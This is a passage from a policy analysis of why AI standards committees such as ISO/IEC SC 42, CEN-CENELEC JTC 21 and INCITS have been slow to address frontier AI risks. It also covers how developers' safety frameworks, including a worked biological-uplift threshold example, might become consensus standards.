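Countries could also have held back proposals because they expected them to be rejected. This would leave no failed ballot, so it is very hard to rule out. The success of China's proposal is some evidence against it, but one proposal doesn't show how members would treat a stricter text. The 2024 outline contained no capability threshold, and members could agree to list biological weapons as a hazard without agreeing on when a developer must stop.

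### Disputes that did become public

Confidentiality makes it harder to infer from a lack of public evidence that experts did not disagree. Draft standards are confidential in both SC 42 and JTC 21, and under the European code of conduct, experts should not reveal who said what without consent. But JTC 21's largest recent dispute became public within days. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group finish the most delayed drafts. Several key people in the work opposed the decision, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that committee members had warned that the measures could undermine consensus. JTC 21's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

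That dispute was about procedure. On 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began, the responsible working group agreed unanimously on the draft quality management standard. The public complaints about content were also unrelated to frontier risk. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards, and the European Commission found problems mainly with their level of technical detail, how they fitted together, and their structure and scope.

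Disagreement may have contributed to the gap indirectly by taking up time. When the European standards fell behind, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that extending the work into 2026 would help to "ensure consensus". JTC 21 also acknowledged, in slides that appear in a Council of the European Union document, that building consensus takes time. A committee still arguing about high-risk systems has less capacity to begin work on frontier models, even if nobody objects to covering them.

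### What the other explanations predict

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Committees began the texts too early | Older texts omit frontier hazards and newer ones name them |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature | Texts name hazards but avoid thresholds and required tests |
| EU law gave the subject to a code of practice | JTC 21 has a gap that SC 42 need not share |
| Few frontier specialists take part | A handful of people do most of the relevant work |
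| Some test content is too sensitive to publish | Texts name hazards and describe methods but omit the test questions |
| Nobody proposed the work until 2026 | No earlier ballots on frontier risk exist, whether passed or failed |

These explanations can all be partly true. The last one needs qualifying, because China's 2024 proposal named frontier hazards in a project on generative AI in general.

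### Texts that committees began before ChatGPT

Hallensleben (2025), JTC 21's chair at the time, writes in *Generative AI and international standardization* that SC 42 set up most of its structure and work programme between 2018 and 2021. ISO/IEC published the management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. If that project took the normal 36 months, it began in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT. On the same assumption, work on the impact assessment guidance published in May 2025 began in May 2022. These dates are estimates, but they suggest that SC 42 could have left frontier hazards out of both texts without any dispute.

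The explanation works less well for newer projects, because a later start makes frontier content possible but doesn't guarantee it. China's 2024 outline names the hazards, as expected, but the public scope of the red-teaming project that ISO/IEC registered in April 2025 does not. Part 8 of the testing series, which began that September, mentions only a "potential for misuse".

### How much AI can change in 36 months

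A committee that starts promptly still has to write for technology that will exist about three years later. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Later readings from the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) and Anthropic (June 2026) are about four months. Over a 36-month project, the two longer doubling times give:

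36 ÷ 4 = 9 doublings, and 2^9 = 512

36 ÷ 7 ≈ 5.1 doublings, and 2^(36/7) ≈ 35

If models could complete one-hour tasks when the project began, then at the faster rate they could complete tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, by the end. At the slower rate they would reach 35 hours, or most of a working week. At the 89-day rate they would reach about 5,000 hours.

These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, since the trend could slow down or speed up. A model that can complete longer tasks also isn't necessarily more dangerous. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a committee that had adopted this test would already need a new one.

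The generative AI amendment to the vocabulary shows a similar change that has already happened. ISO/IEC registered the project in October 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, with a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in METR's January table. National bodies began voting in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes:

214 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 61

METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which would still leave about a 50-fold increase. At a July 2025 panel, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the typical standards cycle "not fit for purpose for what AI needs" (Digital Watch, *High-level AI Standards panel*, 2025).

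Rapid change gives committees a good reason to avoid detailed tests and fixed capability thresholds, but a much weaker reason to avoid naming the hazards. If a committee had written in 2023 that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the warning would still be accurate in 2026.

### Immature tests and sensitive content

Bisconti and Galisai explain that AI tests are difficult to standardise because independent laboratories should get similar results from the same test, but a model can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in the data can greatly reduce its performance. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as stable measurement under controlled variation. A standard could, for instance, accept two laboratories' scores if they were within three percentage points of each other, even if the model's individual answers differed.

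It is also often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A committee could reasonably hesitate to require a safeguard that may not work. But immature tests can also cause disagreement, because specialists who interpret the same results differently may support different thresholds. Such a dispute would be about the science, and better tests could help settle it.

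Sensitive test content probably explains much less of the gap. A useful test question about nerve agents may be dangerous to publish, but a standard could describe how to run the test and leave the questions to a government laboratory. The EU Code shows that a document can name the hazard without revealing anything secret. Secrecy is not among the obstacles Hallensleben lists or the challenges in SC 42's 2025 business plan.

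### The EU's choice and the pause on new projects

The gap at JTC 21 has a simpler explanation, which is that the EU assigned systemic risk from general-purpose models to its Code of Practice. Hallensleben notes that the committee mostly worked on standards the Commission had requested, and that as of late 2024 it had no project specifically on generative AI. He was also unsure what role the committee would have once the Code existed.

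On 30 September 2025, the European technical boards postponed registering any proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request, which made a frontier project even less likely. They acknowledged that some of these proposals responded to market needs. According to ETUC, work on new proposals would have to wait until the public enquiries on the requested standards had finished and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments. At least one of those enquiries did not open until May 2026. A proposal on frontier models could therefore have had to wait even if every member supported it.

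Frontier risk was also not a visible priority for the committees above and around JTC 21. At its May 2025 meeting, JTC 1 called on SC 42 to consider new work on AI's energy consumption (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). The published highlights of its May 2026 meeting cover subjects such as the metaverse and brain-inspired computing but include no decision or dispute on frontier AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). JTC 1 did launch a survey of its committees and national bodies that summer to find future subjects. Hallensleben's list of seven possible generative AI standards includes test methods, watermarks and training licences, but nothing on dangerous capabilities.

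### Who takes part

The number of experts is not the main problem. JTC 21 had more than 140 experts in late 2024. Its May 2025 plenary brought together more than 300, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025), and more than 1,000 others worked in national mirror committees. According to JTC 21's slides, many of the newcomers had never drafted a standard.

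Frontier specialists appear to be scarcer. Hallensleben argues that the engineers a generative AI standard needs mostly work for companies such as OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Meta, which put competing with one another ahead of standards work. He adds that SC 42's broad programme had already fully occupied its experts. The number of roles James Gealy holds also suggests a shortage. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* introduces him as editor of Part 8 of the testing series, co-editor of the European risk-management standard and leader of a new preliminary work item on AI safety.

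Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, takes almost the opposite view of industry's role. It complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. Both accounts may be right, because a large company can pay full-time standards specialists to attend meetings without sending the engineers who test its models.

The European Commission replied that industry plays a central role because companies have the technical knowledge and are the standards' main users. It also cited a survey of JTC 21's experts, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academia and independents together made up more than half. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how many of the independents consult for industry. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence because, according to Hallensleben,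 full-time specialists know the procedures better and find it easier to advance their employers' agendas.

Public funding helps other interests take part. The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. One of them, Small Business Standards, convenes the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. The Commission also names groups that work on children's rights and equality as active participants. These interests probably help explain why JTC 21 pays more attention to discrimination than to biological weapons.

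Outsiders have few ways to see how these interests affect a draft. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. In August 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had no documents showing experts' affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly, although several of its officials can log in to the platform. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also considers the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups unsuitable for JTC 21, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

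The Ombudsman has since called for more openness. Without the minutes and ballot comments, nobody outside the committees can confirm that members never argued about frontier risk.

### Agreement among governments

Governments' public positions give some indirect evidence about whether national bodies would probably clash. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that rival governments worry about essentially the same four dangers listed in the EU Code. It cites laws or guidance from China, the EU, South Korea, Brazil and India, among others. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

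The article is weak evidence by itself, because it promotes a report by the Strategic Foresight Group and argues for a compact based on it. It describes the four risks as undisputed but also calls loss of control the most debated and hardest to define. China's 2024 proposal to SC 42 is better evidence, because it named all four a year before the Code did and the two texts came from very different political systems.

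Governments agree much less on what to do about these hazards. South Korea uses about 10^26 operations of training compute as a reference point for high-performance systems, while the EU's presumption starts at 10^25. The EU can order a developer to recall a model, while the US executive order of June 2026 offers a voluntary scheme for testing before release and rejects mandatory licensing.

A country's position in SC 42 can also differ from its government's, because experts and companies help shape it. The overlap between governments' positions makes it less likely that naming the hazards would have split the committee, but it gives very little evidence about whether members could agree on a threshold.

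### Which explanations fit each body

National disagreement does not explain the gap at IEEE well, because engineers and companies can take part in its standards work without going through national bodies. IEEE's president told the July 2025 panel that its standards are open and consensus-driven. Factions could therefore still block a text, but no public evidence shows that they did so over frontier risk. The closest case of removed content is the chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which IEEE left out of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. The reason is unclear, though later projects on language models and fail-safe design suggest that interest moved to more immediate engineering problems. The evidence on IEEE is too thin for a firmer conclusion.

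For CEN-CENELEC, the legal division of work explains most of the gap. JTC 21 received a request for standards on high-risk systems, fell behind on them, and then had to postpone unrelated proposals. Its members disagreed, but the known disputes were about how to finish the requested work.

ISO/IEC had more freedom to choose the subject. An early start and the shortage of frontier specialists best explain why its older texts omit the hazards, while immature tests and the long development track better explain the missing thresholds. The lack of a dedicated proposal before 2026 is consistent with all of these explanations but doesn't show why nobody made one. Disagreement could matter more once a proposal requires SC 42's members to decide how much dangerous capability is too much, which no public proposal from before 2026 did.

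## Turning developer frameworks into consensus standards

In 2026 an American committee and SC 42 each began work on the safety of advanced models as a separate subject. Each may eventually have to decide how much dangerous capability is too much, but could avoid the question by writing only about process.

### The INCITS frontier project

INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards, is writing a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". On 16 June, in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI invited companies, government, academics and civil society to take part. ANSI lists the project as INCITS 594202x, where "202x" is probably a placeholder for the publication year.

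The project covers the whole risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Unlike SC 42's broader texts, it can address a handful of developers without also having to suit organisations with much lower-risk uses of AI. ANSI gave advanced cybersecurity threats and biological threats as its two examples of the dangers. It did not mention manipulation, and its closest reference to loss of control was a remark about "increasingly autonomous and capable systems" by Rohit Israni, chair of the INCITS AI committee.

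The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publicly supports the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, had argued at a summit in India four months earlier that best practices for frontier risk should now "graduate into actual formal standards", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the programme for a July conference, describes the framework as drawing on leading developers' published risk management processes. It also calls the framework "newly approved", which must refer to approval of the project, since ANSI had said six weeks earlier that the text was still to be developed.

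ANSI has not published the drafters' names. The committee they work under is made up mostly of companies. In 2024, INCITS's *AI* page listed a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft. The participants INCITS listed that year included Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM and Nvidia, but also NIST, the National Security Agency, the State Department and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk.

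At the July conference, Meserole led a discussion of the project with specialists from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), speakers considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling can substitute for data that doesn't exist yet. They also discussed how abstract a standard must be to last, and how to certify systems that their developers keep retraining. No draft, ballot or timetable for the project is public.

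The drafters will have existing work to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include 2025 papers on biosafety thresholds and outside assessments, and 2026 papers on advanced cyber risks and incident reporting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU Code. METR placed it in the public domain, so the drafters could copy from it freely.

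### SC 42's preliminary work item

SC 42's effort is a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Z/Yen described it as new in May 2026 and named James Gealy of SaferAI as its leader. The word "models" in the title matters because the testing standard that Gealy also edits focuses on finished systems. But the word "applications" could shift the focus back to AI used in hospitals and hiring.

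SaferAI wants regulators to set a numerical limit on risk. Gealy can argue for that inside the working group, but an editor has to write what the group agrees on. SC 42 can spend up to 24 months on a preliminary item. If it used all of that time, counting from May 2026, then took 12 weeks to vote on the proposal and the normal 36 months for the project, the text would reach its final vote in about August 2031. If members instead voted to start a project at the beginning of 2027, the 36 months would end at the beginning of 2030.

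### Routes to an international or European standard

A finished American text would not by itself apply outside the United States. The table shows the main ways it, or the results of SC 42's study, could become an international or European document.

| Route | Who has to agree | Usual time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SC 42 project | Two-thirds of voting members, with experts from at least five; national bodies vote again on the draft | Three to four years | International Standard or Technical Specification |
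| Fast track for an existing standard | National bodies, in a 12-week vote on the finished text | About a year | International Standard |
| Publicly Available Specification | A simple majority of SC 42's voting members | About a year | Document that lapses within six years unless SC 42 converts it |
| ISO or CEN workshop agreement | The people who take part in the workshop | About a year | Published agreement without the standing of a standard |
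| European Commission request | Member states, then CEN and CENELEC, then national bodies; the Commission decides whether to cite the result | Almost three and a half years for the first AI Act standard | Harmonised standard |

The one-year figures are typical but not guaranteed. Even a project with a determined sponsor can take longer than its supporters hope. Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for Singapore's government, said in February 2026 that she hoped ISO would take no more than a year to accept the testing methods her country is leading on. By July the project had only a working draft.

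ANSI would be well placed to use the ordinary route. The INCITS committee that is writing the framework also develops the US position in SC 42, so it could recommend that the United States propose its text as a new project, much as NIST plans to do with its zero drafts. Other countries would then have several rounds to change the draft.

The fast track skips those rounds by letting a national body submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote, where as few as 13 votes against could defeat it. A frontier text would be at real risk of defeat because countries that had no part in the drafting would be voting on rules based on the practices of a few American companies, and they could demand a large change only by voting no. China could also point out that SC 42 is already developing China's proposal on generative AI risks, which lists more hazards than ANSI has.

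A workshop agreement requires no national votes. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers could write one together in about a year, which would suit test methods that may soon change. But it would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only a standard requested by the Commission can do that. CEN could still adopt an international text unchanged, as it did with ISO/IEC 23894, and developers could follow that text voluntarily.

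### Rewriting a biological threshold as a requirement

Whichever route a committee chooses, it will have to turn the developers' wording into requirements that an auditor can check. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons if it gives meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to people with a basic relevant background who want to make a known threat. The figures below are illustrative.

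Standards writers must first define the terms. "Novice" could mean someone with one to three years of university study in a life science who has never worked with pathogens. An auditor could check this from participants' records. The definition excludes self-taught hobbyists, chemical engineers and groups of people working together, all of whom OpenAI's looser wording can include. "Known threat" could mean any organism on government export-control lists, but this would miss dangerous organisms that aren't on any list.

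OpenAI's 2021 baseline is harder to convert because nobody can recreate the conditions of that year. Search engines now answer questions with AI, and students recruited for a trial have been using chatbots for years. A standard could give the comparison group a fixed library of documents published before 2022 and a search tool with no AI features. This baseline would be checkable and wouldn't rise with each new AI release. But participants' earlier use of AI would still make the comparison group look more capable than novices were in 2021, which would make the model look less helpful.

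As evidence, the standard could require a randomised trial that compares how well people complete laboratory tasks on a harmless organism with and without the model, with its safeguards removed. It would also need to control the difficulty of the tasks, because if nobody could finish them, both groups would score zero and any model would pass. One remedy is to require that most trained biologists succeed at the same tasks. Even then, specialists would disagree about how much of the measured skill carries over to making a weapon.

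"Meaningful" then has to become a number. Suppose the committee chooses a rise of 15 percentage points in the success rate. In the invented trial at Alder, 10 of 100 novices succeeded without the model and 24 of 100 with it, a rise of 14 points. If the rule looks only at the measured result, Alder is just under the limit. But a trial of this size is imprecise. Its standard error is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.052

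The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is therefore:

0.14 + 1.645 × 0.052 ≈ 0.226

If the rule requires this upper figure to stay below 15 points, Alder's model is well over the limit. The second rule is safer, because a developer can't pass by running a small trial and getting lucky. But models near the limit need much larger trials to pass. With the same success rates, Alder would need about 7,400 people in each group to bring the upper figure below 15 points. A model that raised the success rate only from 10% to 15% could pass with about 60 in each group.

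The last element is what the developer must do. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at this level. A committee could put the whole rule like this:

> Before making a model available outside the organisation, the developer shall run a randomised trial in which at least 100 novices use the model without its safeguards and at least 100 use only the reference library. If the upper 95% confidence limit for the difference in success rates is 15 percentage points or more, the developer shall not make the model available until an independent reviewer has confirmed in writing that its safeguards meet Clause X.

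An auditor could check every part of this rule except Clause X, which would need a second, similar conversion to specify how well the safeguards must work. The rule also doesn't cover use inside the company before release. It bases the decision on a single trial, whereas OpenAI can weigh everything it knows about a model and take precautions before the results are clear, as it did with Astra. The committee could let other evidence trigger the same duty, but someone would then have to judge that evidence, and the auditor would again be checking whether the company had followed its own judgement.

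Enforcement is also limited. If Alder released the model anyway, it would lose its certificate, but a voluntary standard could not take the model off the market.

The exercise suggests that the main obstacle to a numerical threshold is justifying the number rather than drafting the text. The committee would need a reason to choose 15 points over 5 or 30, and no published framework contains one.

### What converts readily and what does not

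ANSI has a five-phase scale for deciding when a subject is ready for standards: premature, exploratory, planning, development and implementation (Bernat, 2024, *Standards Readiness Phases*). The INCITS project puts frontier risk management as a whole in the development phase, but some parts are readier than others. The table lists them with the easiest first.

| Content of developers' frameworks | What a standard could require | What would stay open |
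|---|---|---|
| Roles | Named people who decide, and others who oversee them | How independent the overseers are in practice |
| Documentation | A record of tests, criteria, reasons and decisions | How much of it outsiders can read |
| Incident reporting | A report on defined events within a fixed time | Whether near misses count |
| Evaluation triggers | A new test after a stated period or increase in training compute | How large the increase should be |
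| Test methods | Rules on design, sample size and the version of the model | How results relate to real harm |
| Capability thresholds | A numerical decision rule | The number |
| Acceptable risk | A stated and justified level | The level itself |
| Duty to halt | No release or further training while a stated condition holds | The condition, and what competitors do |

Evaluation triggers also contain numbers, but they belong in the upper half because mistakes in them do less harm. If a trigger is too sensitive, the developer runs an unnecessary test, whereas a wrong release threshold leads it to withhold a safe product or sell a dangerous one.

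Ziosi and colleagues end the Oxford memo with 21 recommendations for future frontier standards, which offer one check on this sorting. The recommendations include clear responsibilities, incident reporting with formal escalation, triggers for calling in outside experts, and reasons for each choice of threshold. None of them supplies a threshold or a level of acceptable risk. They list stopping development among the options that a company should specify in advance, but the memo doesn't say when a company must choose it. Specialists who know both the standards and the frameworks thus made recommendations that fall almost entirely in the upper half of the table. However, they were comparing two kinds of process document, so they may not have been looking for numbers.

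The memo also shows that even the easiest items take some work to standardize. Anthropic gives the main decisions to a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI to a Safety Advisory Group and Microsoft to executive officers. AI is the whole business for some of these companies and one product among many for others, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on fitting the same responsibilities to such different structures. A standard could avoid this problem by requiring separate functions without prescribing job titles.

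People involved in the new work mostly agree on what to standardise first. Lee would start with testing, transparency and incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* aims for standard evaluation protocols, reporting requirements, capability measures and safeguard tests, all of which involve measuring or describing. Meserole expects the overall process to last, but the specific tests and some of the controls to need updating.

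However, their reasons for wanting standards apply least to the content that is easiest to convert. At the summit in India, Meserole and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind both described frontier safety as a collective action problem. Barnhart said that the measures against the most extreme risks can be very expensive, so companies benefit from adopting them together. This is a good argument for a shared duty to halt or a shared minimum for safeguards, because a company that accepts either alone may lose business to one that doesn't. It is a much weaker argument for a shared incident form, which is easier to convert into a standard.

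A duty to halt is also easy to audit, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. It is at the bottom of the table because it depends on a threshold and places the heaviest burden on companies.

### Where the demand comes from

Law is the clearest source of demand for consensus standards. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has also published a plan for federal law (ARI 2026), counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026. Meserole said the first such laws require a framework without specifying its contents, and leave some of those contents to the standards process.

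SB 53 creates real but fairly weak demand for standards. It requires a developer to describe how it uses them, which a developer can do honestly while following very few. Mandatory audits would create stronger demand because auditors need criteria to audit against. ARI proposes federal minimum standards and accredited private organisations to verify them. It also complains that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, developers have a commercial reason to want published criteria, even strict ones.

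Private auditors are less certain to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for US rules, pointed out that a system of private assessors would have to be built from scratch. It thought that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government could be faster and more independent. Government assessors would also need criteria, but they could write their own and keep them confidential, as AI safety institutes do with their tests.

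According to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and that it support industry-led standards. If Congress agrees, a text from INCITS might become the most detailed public rule that American developers have. But these recommendations are about AI applications in particular sectors, and a frontier model doesn't belong to any one sector.

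In Europe, demand for standards comes from the Code of Practice, which requires state-of-the-art methods. A developer that followed a recognised standard could offer that as evidence to the AI Office. Barnhart said that regulators had "made reference to standards that do not yet exist". She added that Google DeepMind had not invested heavily in standards before but now considers them a top priority because it needs them to comply. Her account is consistent with the shortage of frontier specialists on the committees and suggests that it may ease.

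Customers want standards too, but mostly for other reasons. Esther Tetruashvily, who leads OpenAI's standards work, said that the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sends a signal to the market. Lee noted that no law had required it, and suggested that companies use certificates to set themselves apart. Customers ask Tetruashvily whether a product is accurate and reliable, and whether using it will get them into legal trouble. A bank that rents a model has no obvious reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger grow a pathogen. The bank would suffer from the public reaction to a disaster, as would every developer, but its purchasing department can't put that risk in a contract.

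Insurers could fill this gap if liability law made developers pay for severe harm, because an insurer would want evidence of care before selling them cover. The Institute for Security and Technology considered liability the least developed part of the US blueprint, but also the part that would attach consequences to its other duties.

### Weak rules and frozen practice

An audience member at the summit asked the panel how anyone could know that an industry-driven programme wouldn't produce something that "cheaply satisfies the industry". The worry applies to INCITS because its framework will draw on the policies of the companies it is meant to guide.

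Barnhart replied that the law sets a minimum, and that regulators won't accept a standard as evidence of compliance if companies make it too abstract or settle for the lowest common denominator. This argument is persuasive for Europe, where the Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard. It is less persuasive for California, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use standards but doesn't require anyone to approve those standards first.

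Meserole answered that standards bodies are open by definition, which gives their work a legitimacy that a text from industry or government alone often lacks. ANSI's procedures partly support him, since they require a balance of interests, public comment and a right of appeal. But Etienne Chaponniere, who leads Qualcomm's work on technical standards, told the panel that many smaller companies can't spare people to attend. Non-profits and universities have the same problem.

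*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly treat developers' frameworks as a way to hold them to account. Without a shared standard, each company therefore writes the rule that applies to it. Even a mediocre standard could improve on the weakest frameworks, but a company with a stricter framework might relax it to the common level and still be certified. INCITS could reduce that risk by requiring developers to follow their own published policy wherever it is stricter than the standard.

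The same study assesses 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Reviewers could score the INCITS draft against the same criteria to check whether it merely repeats what companies already do. If it scored no higher than the frameworks it came from, the committee would have added little beyond legitimacy.

The audience member also pointed out that government may lack the skill to notice a weak rule, and none of the panellists who replied had much of an answer. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that the US government testing centre's reviews of new models would carry weight only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

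Another fear is that a standard would lock in poor practice. ISO reviews its standards every five years and the IEC every three to twelve, according to Ziosi and colleagues, while Anthropic revised its safety policy five times in the first seven months of 2026. Meserole proposes putting only the process in the main standard and letting the tests change. Amanda Craig, who leads Microsoft's public policy work on AI, similarly called for modular standards, so that committees don't have to start over each time testing advances.

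Under existing ISO/IEC rules, a reference to another document without a year applies to its latest edition. A durable standard on process could therefore refer to a separate specification for biological tests, and SC 42 could replace the specification without reopening the standard. Developers would have less certainty, however, and might have to pass a harder test because of a revision they had opposed. If the committee cited a specific year's edition to prevent that, the old test would remain in force until someone amended the main standard.

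Even with the parts separated, it is unclear what a certificate should cover when the model keeps changing. Suppose Alder updates its model every month and a trial with 200 novices takes four months. By the time the result arrives, the model customers are using is four updates newer than the one the novices tried. Alder could run a quick automated test on each update, with a new trial required only if the score rose by a set amount. An auditor could then certify that Alder follows this procedure, but the certificate would not show that the version on sale had been through a trial.
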